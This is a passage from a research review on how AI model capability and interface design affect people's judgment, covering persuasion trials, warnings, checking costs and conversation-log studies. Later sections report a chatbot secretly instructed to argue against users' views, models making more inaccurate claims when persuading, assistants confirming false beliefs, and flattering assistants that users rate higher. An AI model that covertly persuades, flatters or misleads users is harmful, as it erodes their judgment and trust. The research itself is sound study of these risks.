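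ChatGPT was right about two-thirds of the time in both groups, so the reflection group didn't get better advice. The fall in accepted wrong advice is large (odds ratio 0.40, interval 0.28 to 0.56). Students in both groups had committed to an answer before consulting ChatGPT, so the fall shows what the extra questions can add to answering first. The 62.4% overstates how often students gave in, because Ren counted any final answer that matched ChatGPT's wrong one, including those the student had already chosen alone.

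The gain in correct answers is much less certain. Reflection was associated with 2.7 more correct answers per 100 questions than open ChatGPT, with an interval of roughly −1 to 6. This gain is also smaller than the fall in accepted errors would suggest. ChatGPT was wrong on about 33 of every 100 questions, and reflection stopped students from accepting 7 or 8 of those wrong answers. Some students must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or rejected more of ChatGPT's correct answers.

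Ren reports that both groups usually followed correct advice but gives no percentages for this in the text, and the published averages are inconsistent. In the open group, final answers reportedly matched ChatGPT's recommendation only 59% of the time. Out of 100 questions, ChatGPT was wrong on 34 and students followed it on 21 of those, so they got at most 13 of the 34 right. They got 72 right in total, so at least 59 of their correct answers must have matched ChatGPT's. Adding the 21 wrong answers gives a match rate of at least 80%, not 59%. The reflection group's figures have the same problem. Until someone resolves it, the trial is encouraging evidence that reflection helps people resist bad advice, but it can't show that they kept following good advice.

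The balance also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that every wrong recommendation a student resists becomes a correct answer, and every correct one a student refuses becomes an error. With ChatGPT right on 67 questions out of 100, the reflection step increases the number of correct answers if it makes students refuse less than about an additional 11% of the correct advice. If the model were right on 95, the same step would prevent only about one error in 100 questions, and refusing just over an additional 1% of the correct advice would cancel that gain. The step would still add 18 seconds per question, or half an hour in total. As models improve, reflection has to be used more selectively, for instance only where an error would be serious or the model is likely to be wrong.

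### Commenting on a draft or supplying one

The reflection step came after the model's answer. A writing assistant can instead let the person write first and have the model comment. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2026) compared both arrangements, among others, in one setting with one model in *The impact of generative AI on social media*. They put 680 Americans into groups of five on a discussion site built for the experiment. Each group discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and a universal basic income for ten minutes each.

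Some groups had no AI. Each of the others had one of four tools, all running on GPT-4o. The chat tool was an open conversation in a side window. Conversation starters suggested ways to join the discussion. The feedback tool commented on a draft the user had begun. The suggestion tool offered three finished replies, one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing.

| Tool | Used it at least once | Would use it on social media (1–5) |
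|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94% | 3.97 |
| Feedback on a draft | 75% | 3.82 |
| Conversation starters | 72% | 3.54 |
| Finished replies | 64% | 3.94 |

People who received feedback wrote the first draft themselves and often kept it, leaving it unchanged in 42% of cases in the discussion of cats and dogs. In the political discussion, the most common revision was to the argument. Some found the tool exhausting. When people were given finished replies to choose from, they picked the agreeing one 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21%, though every set contained one of each. They may simply have agreed with most of the comments. Møller and colleagues don't report how often people without AI agreed, so it's unclear whether the menu made anyone more agreeable.

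All four tools made comments longer. The chat group averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 without AI. Every tool also led to more "dislike" reactions, and participants in all the AI groups except those with finished replies rated the replies they received lower than the control group did. The draft-first tool therefore had no clear advantage in quality. People in the feedback groups were more likely to feel that others shared their values (42.5%, compared with 33.9%).

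Only 13% to 16% of the comments in the chat groups shared text directly with the AI's answers. Møller and colleagues take this to mean that people mostly used the chat for ideas and clarification. The low overlap suggests little copying, but it is weak evidence about influence, because the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed often adopted the model's points in their own words. The experiment didn't measure opinions before and after, so it can't show which tool displaced judgment. Its effective sample is also smaller than the number of participants, because people in a group reply to each other, and each condition had only about 27 groups.

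An older field experiment, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, also let people write first. In October 2022, 1,574 people talked about politics online. After they wrote a message, an AI offered to rephrase it more politely or in a way that acknowledged the other person's view. They accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 rephrasings. The high acceptance rate could mean that the rephrasings kept what people meant, or that people approved them as easily as Röttger and colleagues' participants, who also wrote first, approved exaggerated paragraphs.

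Writing before getting AI input has clearer benefits as practice. Fan reports that Kumar and colleagues had people practise empathetic communication while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. In this trial of 968 people, most of the measured skills improved by nearly one standard deviation. The person does all the writing in this setup, so the AI's contribution can't replace it.

### Why warnings work in some tasks

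A warning is the easiest interface change to make because it only adds a sentence to the screen. The experiments on slanted autocomplete suggestions found no benefit from warning writers of bias, but two other lines of research found some benefit from warnings.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) reused their task of classifying tissue samples with help from an AI that makes systematic mistakes. In the first experiment, they told 64 students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told 52 others that it was right 80% of the time, and told another 59 nothing about its accuracy. The first two messages are equivalent, but the one about errors did more to stop students from following wrong recommendations and from repeating the AI's mistakes once they no longer had its help. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be mistaken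 or biased also reduced how much of the AI's bias participants picked up.

The third experiment added a group that worked without the AI throughout. People who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than this group. People can do this task almost perfectly alone, so removing the AI would have protected them better than any warning. Because they needed hardly any advice, the experiments can't show whether the warnings also made people refuse useful advice.

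DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, also found that a model was less persuasive when people had read that it was biased against their political side. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward sources from the opposing political side. In the stronger version, they also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party.

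Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86, or 28% less (interval 16% to 40%), and after the milder one by 0.93. A message that mentioned bias without saying whom it was against reduced the persuasion less than either warning did. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, and afterwards they trusted AI slightly less in general.

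Here, a warning meant to protect people left more of them with misconceptions. Without a warning, 34% of those who had firmly held a misconception gave it up entirely, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. A label about political bias makes people resist arguments without helping them tell good ones from bad.

Sample size is one possible explanation for why these warnings had a detectable effect and those on autocomplete didn't. The chatbot moved opinions by more than 0.8 standard deviations, so a 28% reduction in its effect was easy to detect with over 500 people in each group. The autocomplete experiment had smaller groups and probably a much smaller effect, so it could easily have missed a 28% reduction. Its warnings may therefore have reduced the effect by as large a proportion as the political label did.

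If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that some people can act on a warning more easily than others. Someone classifying tissue can look again and see which colour is more common, and someone talking to a chatbot can identify its claim and type an objection. A writer who knows that her inline suggestions lean one way has no one to argue with and little to check, since each suggestion may well be true. Röttger and colleagues' notice about exaggeration, which also had no detectable effect, left writers with the same difficulty.

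The content of the warning probably matters too. People who read "biased against your party" know which direction to push and have a motive for doing so, unlike people who read only "biased." Researchers could test these explanations by giving everyone the same arguments on the same issue, either inline or in a chat, with a warning that either names the direction of the bias or doesn't. If the chat group resists and the inline group doesn't, then whether a warning works depends on the interface.

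### Which changes protect judgment

No interface change has proved reliable in every task. Giving learners hints instead of answers has the best support, because a large randomised experiment measured what students could do afterwards. Students who had used GPT Tutor, the tool that gave hints, only matched those who had worked without AI. Beginners also need enough instruction to act on a hint.

For decisions, requiring people to answer a question about the reasons behind a recommendation looks more promising than only asking them to commit to their own answer first. Ren's students all committed first, and open ChatGPT still led many of them to a wrong answer. But the psychiatric study gives reason not to treat any forcing design as a general remedy. Adding more steps won't reliably help either, since two exercises were no better than one in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. Explanations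 help mainly when people can check them with little effort. In some tasks, warnings reduce the influence of a wrong or biased model without removing it, and they can make people reject a correct one.

The evidence on opinions is thinnest for slanted inline suggestions, where the interface seems to have the most influence. None of these experiments showed that a design keeps such suggestions from shifting a writer's attitude. An obvious design to test would ask writers to list arguments on both sides before the first suggestion appears. This would take a minute or two, and a trial would need to measure whether writers still learned from the suggestions that were right.

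## Experiments that change the model and keep the interface

If presentation mattered more than capability, putting a stronger model behind the same chat window would change little for its users. Researchers have tested this less often than they have compared interfaces, but one set of experiments, on political persuasion, is far larger than any of the studies of slanted suggestions.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

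In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive chat.

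The researchers varied the model's size, its further training, its instructions and the information it had about the user. They also had some people read a 200-word message from the model instead of chatting with it.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024, same size but different further training | 3.5 |
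| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation, using information about the user | 0.4 |
| A chat instead of a written message, same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Size seems to have a weak effect in this table partly because a tenfold increase is a small step in AI development. Among the models the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, the largest used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest. At the 1.8 points per tenfold increase found for this group, that is a difference of nearly 7 points, more than any other change in the table. Further training also changes what a model can do, so the 3.5 points between the two versions of GPT-4o are also evidence that capability matters.

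Size predicted persuasiveness poorly among commercial models, whose developers train them in different ways. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger. Reply selection also raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's effect.

The last row of the table shows an interface effect. Hackenburg and colleagues increased persuasion by replacing a 200-word message with a chat. Based on their estimate of the effect of model size, a developer would need 70 to 180 times as much training computation to get the same gain. But a chat also takes longer and contains more text than the message, so the back-and-forth may not account for the whole gain.

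The models seemed to persuade mainly by supplying information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When prompted to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78% to 62%.

### Expert debaters against a slowed-down AI

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of task to compare more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win £1,000. The people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

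The AI clearly outperformed the human persuaders, and none of their individual estimates exceeded its average. Then 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. In the same round, the researchers also tested an AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length.

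| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval of about 1.7 points either way.

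Speed and length belong partly to the model. No debater can write 300 relevant words in a second, and a weak model could do so only by padding or inventing. Length is also a habit that models pick up in training. When the researchers told the models to write about 51 words, some kept writing more and others less, so the researchers reset the target every day:

next target = (51 − share collected × average so far) / (1 − share collected).

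For example, if the first 40% of the conversations had averaged 60 words per message, the next target would be (51 − 24) / 0.6 = 45.

But the speed and length of replies are also part of the interface, because a company can delay a reply by 92 seconds or cap its length without retraining the model. In this experiment, doing both removed about 30% of the AI's effect. The interface also slowed the human persuaders, because the researchers had disabled pasting and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for an answer. If they could have pasted in prepared arguments, they might have narrowed the gap with the AI.

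Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead mostly to the number of claims it could make. The restrictions cut that number from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across the 13 conditions the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only four or five per conversation and still tied with an AI that made 12. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

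AI also outperformed people in a separate experiment where participants could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers. Most of the effect on opinions faded, however. At follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. These figures come from isolated conversations, not weeks of ordinary use.

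### Do people check a better AI less?

A stronger model can also replace people's judgment without arguing for anything, because people have less reason to check a model that is usually right. In the best-known experiment on this, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which predates today's chatbots, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The correct answers came from test scores in an international survey.

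Some recruiters worked alone. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate to expect it to be. The results below cover the last 32 applications, after a practice phase with feedback. They combine the unaided group's averages with the estimated effects of each AI.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Almost perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
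| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time than those with the 75% AI, but about as much as those with no AI. So the weaker AI may have made people work harder, and the better one didn't clearly make them lazy. The extra work had little effect on the share of correct decisions. On a 10-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

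Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74% if they had accepted everything from the 85%-accurate AI without reading. The AI was wrong in about 15 cases out of 100, but they overruled it in 26, so at least 11 of those decisions rejected good advice. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. The better one was described as having performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the other "well" with "some mistakes". The wording could have caused part of the difference in effort.

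### Stronger models and what people get from them

The recruiters' results fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g is nearly the same as d), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54), but better than the person alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46).

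One of the pooled studies shows this clearly because its tasks had the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%. People spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

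They found no significant effect from showing the AI's confidence or an explanation. But over 95% of the systems worked in the same basic way, with the AI giving its input and the person making the final decision, so this is limited evidence that design matters less than capability. Only three experiments had divided the task between person and AI in advance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 reanalysis, raises the possibility that the losses come partly from experiments that give people too little feedback to learn from.

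Newer models haven't changed the main result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations and a division of labour were both associated with larger gains over people working alone. These associations don't establish cause, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

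A better model doesn't always lead to better work from its users. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned over 500 consultants, analysts and managers to work with no AI or with one of 13 models, all offered through the same website. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. Models trained with more computation produced better work on their own, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat. Merali concludes that people stop at a standard they find good enough. Pay may have encouraged this, since a grade of 5 out of 7 earned the same bonus as a 7. But in an earlier experiment with 300 translators, Merali (2024) found that both speed and quality improved with larger models.

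In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in a chat with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. On their own, GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right and Llama 39%, a gap of 32 points. GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 points and Llama by 16, but these estimates are uncertain enough that the two gains may not differ. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone.

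People also need to notice how good the model is. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports experiments where researchers secretly controlled whether an assistant gave right or wrong answers to reasoning puzzles. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people got about 46% right without AI, 71% when the assistant was right and 31% when it was wrong, a 40-percentage-point difference between right and wrong answers with the same interface. Those who consulted the assistant followed over 90% of its correct advice and about 80% of its wrong advice.

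This is strong evidence that the model matters, but it doesn't show that people sensibly rely more on better models. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment whose researchers chose a model because it was usually wrong on their questions. People got 27% right without the model and 9% with it. Paying people who used the model for correct answers raised their score only to 16%. Feedback may help more, since Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that the puzzle-solvers were far more likely to override wrong advice when they got both payment for accuracy and immediate feedback.

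### When checking pays

Whether someone should check a model's output depends on more than how often it is wrong. Checking pays when

p × k × L > c,

where p is the chance of an error, k is the chance that a check catches it, L is the loss if nobody catches it and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes 1 minute and catches half of all errors, and a missed error costs 30 minutes. Checking then pays only if errors occur in more than 1 / (0.5 × 30), or about 6.7%, of cases.

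Dell'Acqua uses a simpler version, in which checking always reveals the right answer and a mistake counts as a loss of 1, so people check only if p is greater than c. They check everything and make no mistakes when the AI is useless, and there is nothing to catch when it is perfect. If the AI is somewhere in between, they let some errors through, so a better AI can lead to more mistakes. This can be rational, because the time they save can outweigh the errors they miss.

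The table keeps k at 0.5 and L at 30 minutes, and shows the average time gained or lost by checking one draft.

| | A check takes 1 minute | A check takes 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong in 10% of cases | 0.5 minutes gained | 1.25 minutes gained |
| Model wrong in 3% of cases | 0.55 minutes lost | 0.2 minutes gained |

If checking a draft takes one minute, accepting drafts unread would be careless with the first model but sensible with the second. A design that cuts the check to 15 seconds lowers the threshold for checking to about 1.7%, which makes checking worthwhile again even with the better model.

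Some designs do make checking easier. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about as well with a few retrieved passages as with the full source document, and did so faster. AI explanations were also quick to use, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate. In terms of the rule, the explanations lowered both c and k. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people the evidence without the model's verdict during fact-checking raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the model was right, and did no harm when it was wrong.

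The chance of catching an error can be much lower than one half. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where the model had low confidence, 61% of people adopted its suggestion when it was wrong. Those who rejected it were right only 29% of the time, so only about 11% of cases (0.39 × 0.29) ended in a correct answer. A one-minute check that worked no better would be worth the time only if the error rate were above about 30%.

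The rule also helps explain why long, fast replies are hard to resist. Checking 37 claims at a minute each would take over half an hour, more than twice as long as a typical conversation in the 2026 persuasion experiments. Participants were also poor at sensing falsehoods. Their feeling that a persuader had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

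### Where the rule fails

The rule compares errors with the 6.7% figure, but a question of value, like the forum writer's, may not have any errors to compare. A more capable model makes fewer false claims, so its draft is safer to accept as a source of facts but not as a statement of what she cares about.

It also counts only the loss to the person who checks. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 15% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject her in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases (0.15⁵). If all five follow the same model, which is also wrong 15% of the time, they all reject her in 15% of cases. Each employer makes no more mistakes than before and may save time, but when the model wrongly rejects her, no other employer decides differently. With millions of users, an error too small to be worth checking for any one of them can still justify extensive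 checking by someone else, such as the developer.

A different problem is that k depends on how often people have checked before. Someone who stops checking because the model is good may get worse at spotting errors. If k falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold in the example doubles to 13.3%, so checking seems less worthwhile and the person practises even less. Each decision to skip a check can be correct at the time, but together these decisions can leave nobody able to catch a serious error later, or to do the work if the model is unavailable. To account for this, the rule would have to add the value of practice to the benefit of each check.

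### An experiment that varies both

Capability and design look like competing explanations mainly because most experiments vary only one of them. The AI's lead over the coached debaters needed both a model that could produce dozens of relevant claims and an interface that delivered them at once. In the checking example, a faster check changes the best decision only with the better model. The evidence therefore favours the view that the effect of one depends on the other, though no experiment described here establishes how large this interaction is.

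Two existing comparisons come close. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, chatting instead of reading a message added 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with the larger GPT-4.5. The gap might mean that stronger models gain more from conversation, but it is small and the figures come from separate studies. Riedl and Weidmann analysed older data in which people received fixed advice and couldn't reply to the AI. On every question the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people working alone, which wasn't true of the people who could chat. The questions and the AI systems also differed, so chatting may not explain the difference.

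A proper test would randomly assign each person a weaker or a stronger model, and either a box with a finished answer in it or an empty box with a chat beside it. All four groups would answer the same questions. The interaction is the difference between the two interfaces with the stronger model, minus the same difference with the weaker one.

A stronger model makes fewer errors, but its errors may be more convincing. To separate these effects, the researchers could plant the same number of errors in both models' answers and have each model write its own justification for them. Some of the questions should be matters of opinion, with participants' attitudes measured before the experiment and some weeks after, because counting the errors people catch doesn't measure changes in their opinions.

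Such an experiment would have to be large, because detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall interface effect of the same size. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected in 2024 that the factors they studied interact, but even 106 experiments were too few to test this. If the gap between interfaces were the same with both models, employers could choose a model and an interface separately. If it grew with the stronger model, the many interface studies that used GPT-4o or older models would understate how much design matters now.

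## Long-term use, and who chooses the defaults

Even an experiment that varied both the model and the interface would probably last an hour or less, with participants paid to do a task. Ordinary users use the same assistant every day, mostly for subjects far from politics, and they can stop using it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a slanted assistant still changes opinions under conditions closer to ordinary use.

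### A chatbot that waited for an opening

The three political scientists built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For the next eight weeks, up to late September 2026, 1,422 of them had a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The instruction limited this to one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty.

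The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without the instruction. In the final survey, 632 of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

Eight weeks with the slanted chatbot moved attitudes toward its side by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a UBI of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of chatbot use would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the single conversation by 21. The 95% interval for the hidden persuasion runs from about zero to 0.07, so the true effect could be zero. It is very unlikely to be as large as the d of about 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found for held attitudes after a few minutes of writing.

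The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations, or roughly twice per person in eight weeks, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues had expected it to reach nearly everyone. After five weeks it had reached only a third, so they added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested topics about money and the economy on the home page. Three weeks later it had reached 60%. At the earlier pace, that would have taken 11 more weeks. The hidden instruction stayed the same throughout, so changing the digest and home page apparently did more to spread the message than several weeks of waiting for users to raise a relevant topic.

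Rarity explains only part of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36, as the researchers' estimates for narrower groups show.

| Group | Shift toward the chatbot's side (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone given the slanted chatbot | 0.034 |
| Those with whom it argued its side at least once | 0.07 |
| The same, among people with an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| People who had the openly persuasive conversation just before answering | 0.36 |

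Leaving out the people the chatbot never argued with doubles the effect. Looking only at people who had recently given it an opening to argue doubles the effect again, which would make sense if people forget a passing argument within days. But the researchers did this second analysis after seeing the data, and people who had talked about money the day before may differ from the rest. The remaining gap probably has to do with how much the chatbot said. The sentences naming UBI had a median total of 54 words in a conversation with the slanted chatbot and 212 in the open one, where people also had to respond to the argument.

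A smaller test on the same service is closer to the forum question about social media. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a positive view and others a balanced one. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. Neither of the large autocomplete experiments had a follow-up like this. The result makes it less likely that such shifts disappear within hours, although it comes from a chat rather than inline suggestions.

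### Whether this is reassuring about inline suggestions

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. A few weeks before the experiment ended, Simon (2026) made a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, arguing that persuading people is easier than getting their attention.

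A company could raise politics more often, but its users might notice. Even with this restrained instruction, people rated the chatbot slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did (by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations), and they were a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They didn't send noticeably fewer messages, but they earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so the experiment can't show how many would have left without the payment.

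The researchers chose UBI as the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it, which made persuasion easier than it would normally be. But persuasion was also harder in some ways, because participants knew they might see persuasive material and the model was only instructed to persuade, whereas a determined company could train one to do it. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the effect was so small.

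Inline suggestions don't have the problem of getting attention. They appear at the moment when a person is working out what to write, and Bhat and colleagues found that writers read them even when they would have preferred not to. Whether this makes them more dangerous than the chatbot depends on two numbers:

average shift = share of users reached × average shift among those reached.

For the chatbot, this is about 0.51 × 0.068, or 0.035. If slanted suggestions shift the people who see them by 0.2, they would need to reach only 17% of users to have the same average effect. This assumes that their effect lasts until someone measures it, as the chatbot's had to.

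But reaching even one in six might take a long time on most issues. An inline assistant continues the writer's sentence, so it can't bring up abortion in an email about a delivery. On the researchers' service, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, and people may not write about them much more often elsewhere. People who do write about them are likely to be unusually interested in politics and harder to persuade. For inline suggestions too, real use is therefore probably less persuasive than a survey experiment, at least in its effect on the average user's attitude to a single political issue.

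It is much less informative about expressed views, which the field experiment didn't measure. Someone who writes about abortion once a year may do so in a post that hundreds of people read, and a slanted suggestion can change that post whether or not the writer's own opinion changes. The rarity of such topics also doesn't protect against a slant that isn't tied to a topic, which can affect almost anything people write. Röttger and colleagues found that AI paragraphs made writers seem more confident, and the Indian writers in Agarwal and colleagues' study drifted toward American phrasing even in an email asking for leave.

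### Conversations in which people hand over a judgment

A model can displace users' judgment through a hidden slant, but users also ask it to judge for them. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own product and the source of most of their data.

They couldn't see what users valued or how users acted afterwards, so they mostly rated the potential for harm. A smaller model picked out conversations that might be relevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each one from "none" to "severe" on three measures. The first was whether the assistant might give the user false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion. The second was whether the user left moral judgments to the assistant, and the third was whether the user left it personal decisions or actions that depended on the user's values.

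Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The other two kinds fell between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, around 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. Software development made up about 40% of Claude use, which partly explains the low overall rate.

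In one group of conversations, the assistant wrote messages for users to send word for word to a romantic interest, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait. Users came back after each reply for the next message. They nearly always asked for the verdict or the script, and few objected to what they got, so the assistant seldom had to push its advice on them.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.018% of conversations, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted, saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted a false belief. These are probably undercounts, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to return to the same chat and say so.

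The ratings are approximate. Over 95% of the model's scores were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "mild" case scored as "moderate" counts as agreement. This affects the 8% figure, which depends on where "moderate" begins.

Logs like these can't show that the assistant caused anyone to give up a judgment. Someone who asks Claude what to say to a partner might otherwise have asked a friend, or copied a line from a website. People in a crisis may be more likely both to consult a chatbot and to defer to whoever answers. Rates of potential harm did rise with signs of vulnerability, but that would happen even if the assistant had no influence. The researchers also studied conversations one at a time, so they couldn't see whether a person became more dependent over several months.

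The trend over time has the same weakness. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Two new Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise continued over several months, and Sharma and colleagues list other possible causes. People may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems with a chatbot. Complaints about basic mistakes may also have become less common as the models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the data.

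To measure the assistant's effect, researchers would have to randomise how it responds when someone asks for a verdict. It could give half of the users a verdict right away, and first ask the other half what matters to them. Some weeks later, the researchers could ask everyone whether they stand by what they did.

### What users reward

Companies can see how users rate an assistant much sooner than they can see whether it helped them. Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average on all three measures. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it, but above average when users had come to believe something false. Users apparently give lower ratings for harms they notice, and it is hard for people to notice that they believe something false.

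Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people rate a flattering assistant. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, an "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and disagree politely where necessary, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly flattering. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right on 82% of questions, the ordinary one on 60% and the strongly flattering one on 9%. On neutral questions, without that pressure, all four did about equally well.

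The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither flattering version did significantly better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already flattered people. In one test with opinion questions, its answers matched the user's stated view 72% of the time, while a neutral version's would match 50% of the time.

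People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. The clearest sign of an effect was in their confidence, which fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% of those with the ordinary one. Losing some confidence on a contested question may be good, though most people don't enjoy it.

In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, got feedback from one version of the assistant and revised them. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for those who used the ordinary one. Another AI model graded the final emails and found no significant difference in quality. So the version that challenged people more didn't clearly help them write better, at least on short complaints about headphones or noisy neighbours.

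These results don't show that people prefer to be wrong. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Their instructions changed the assistant's tone along with how often it agreed, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a small benefit from extra flattery.

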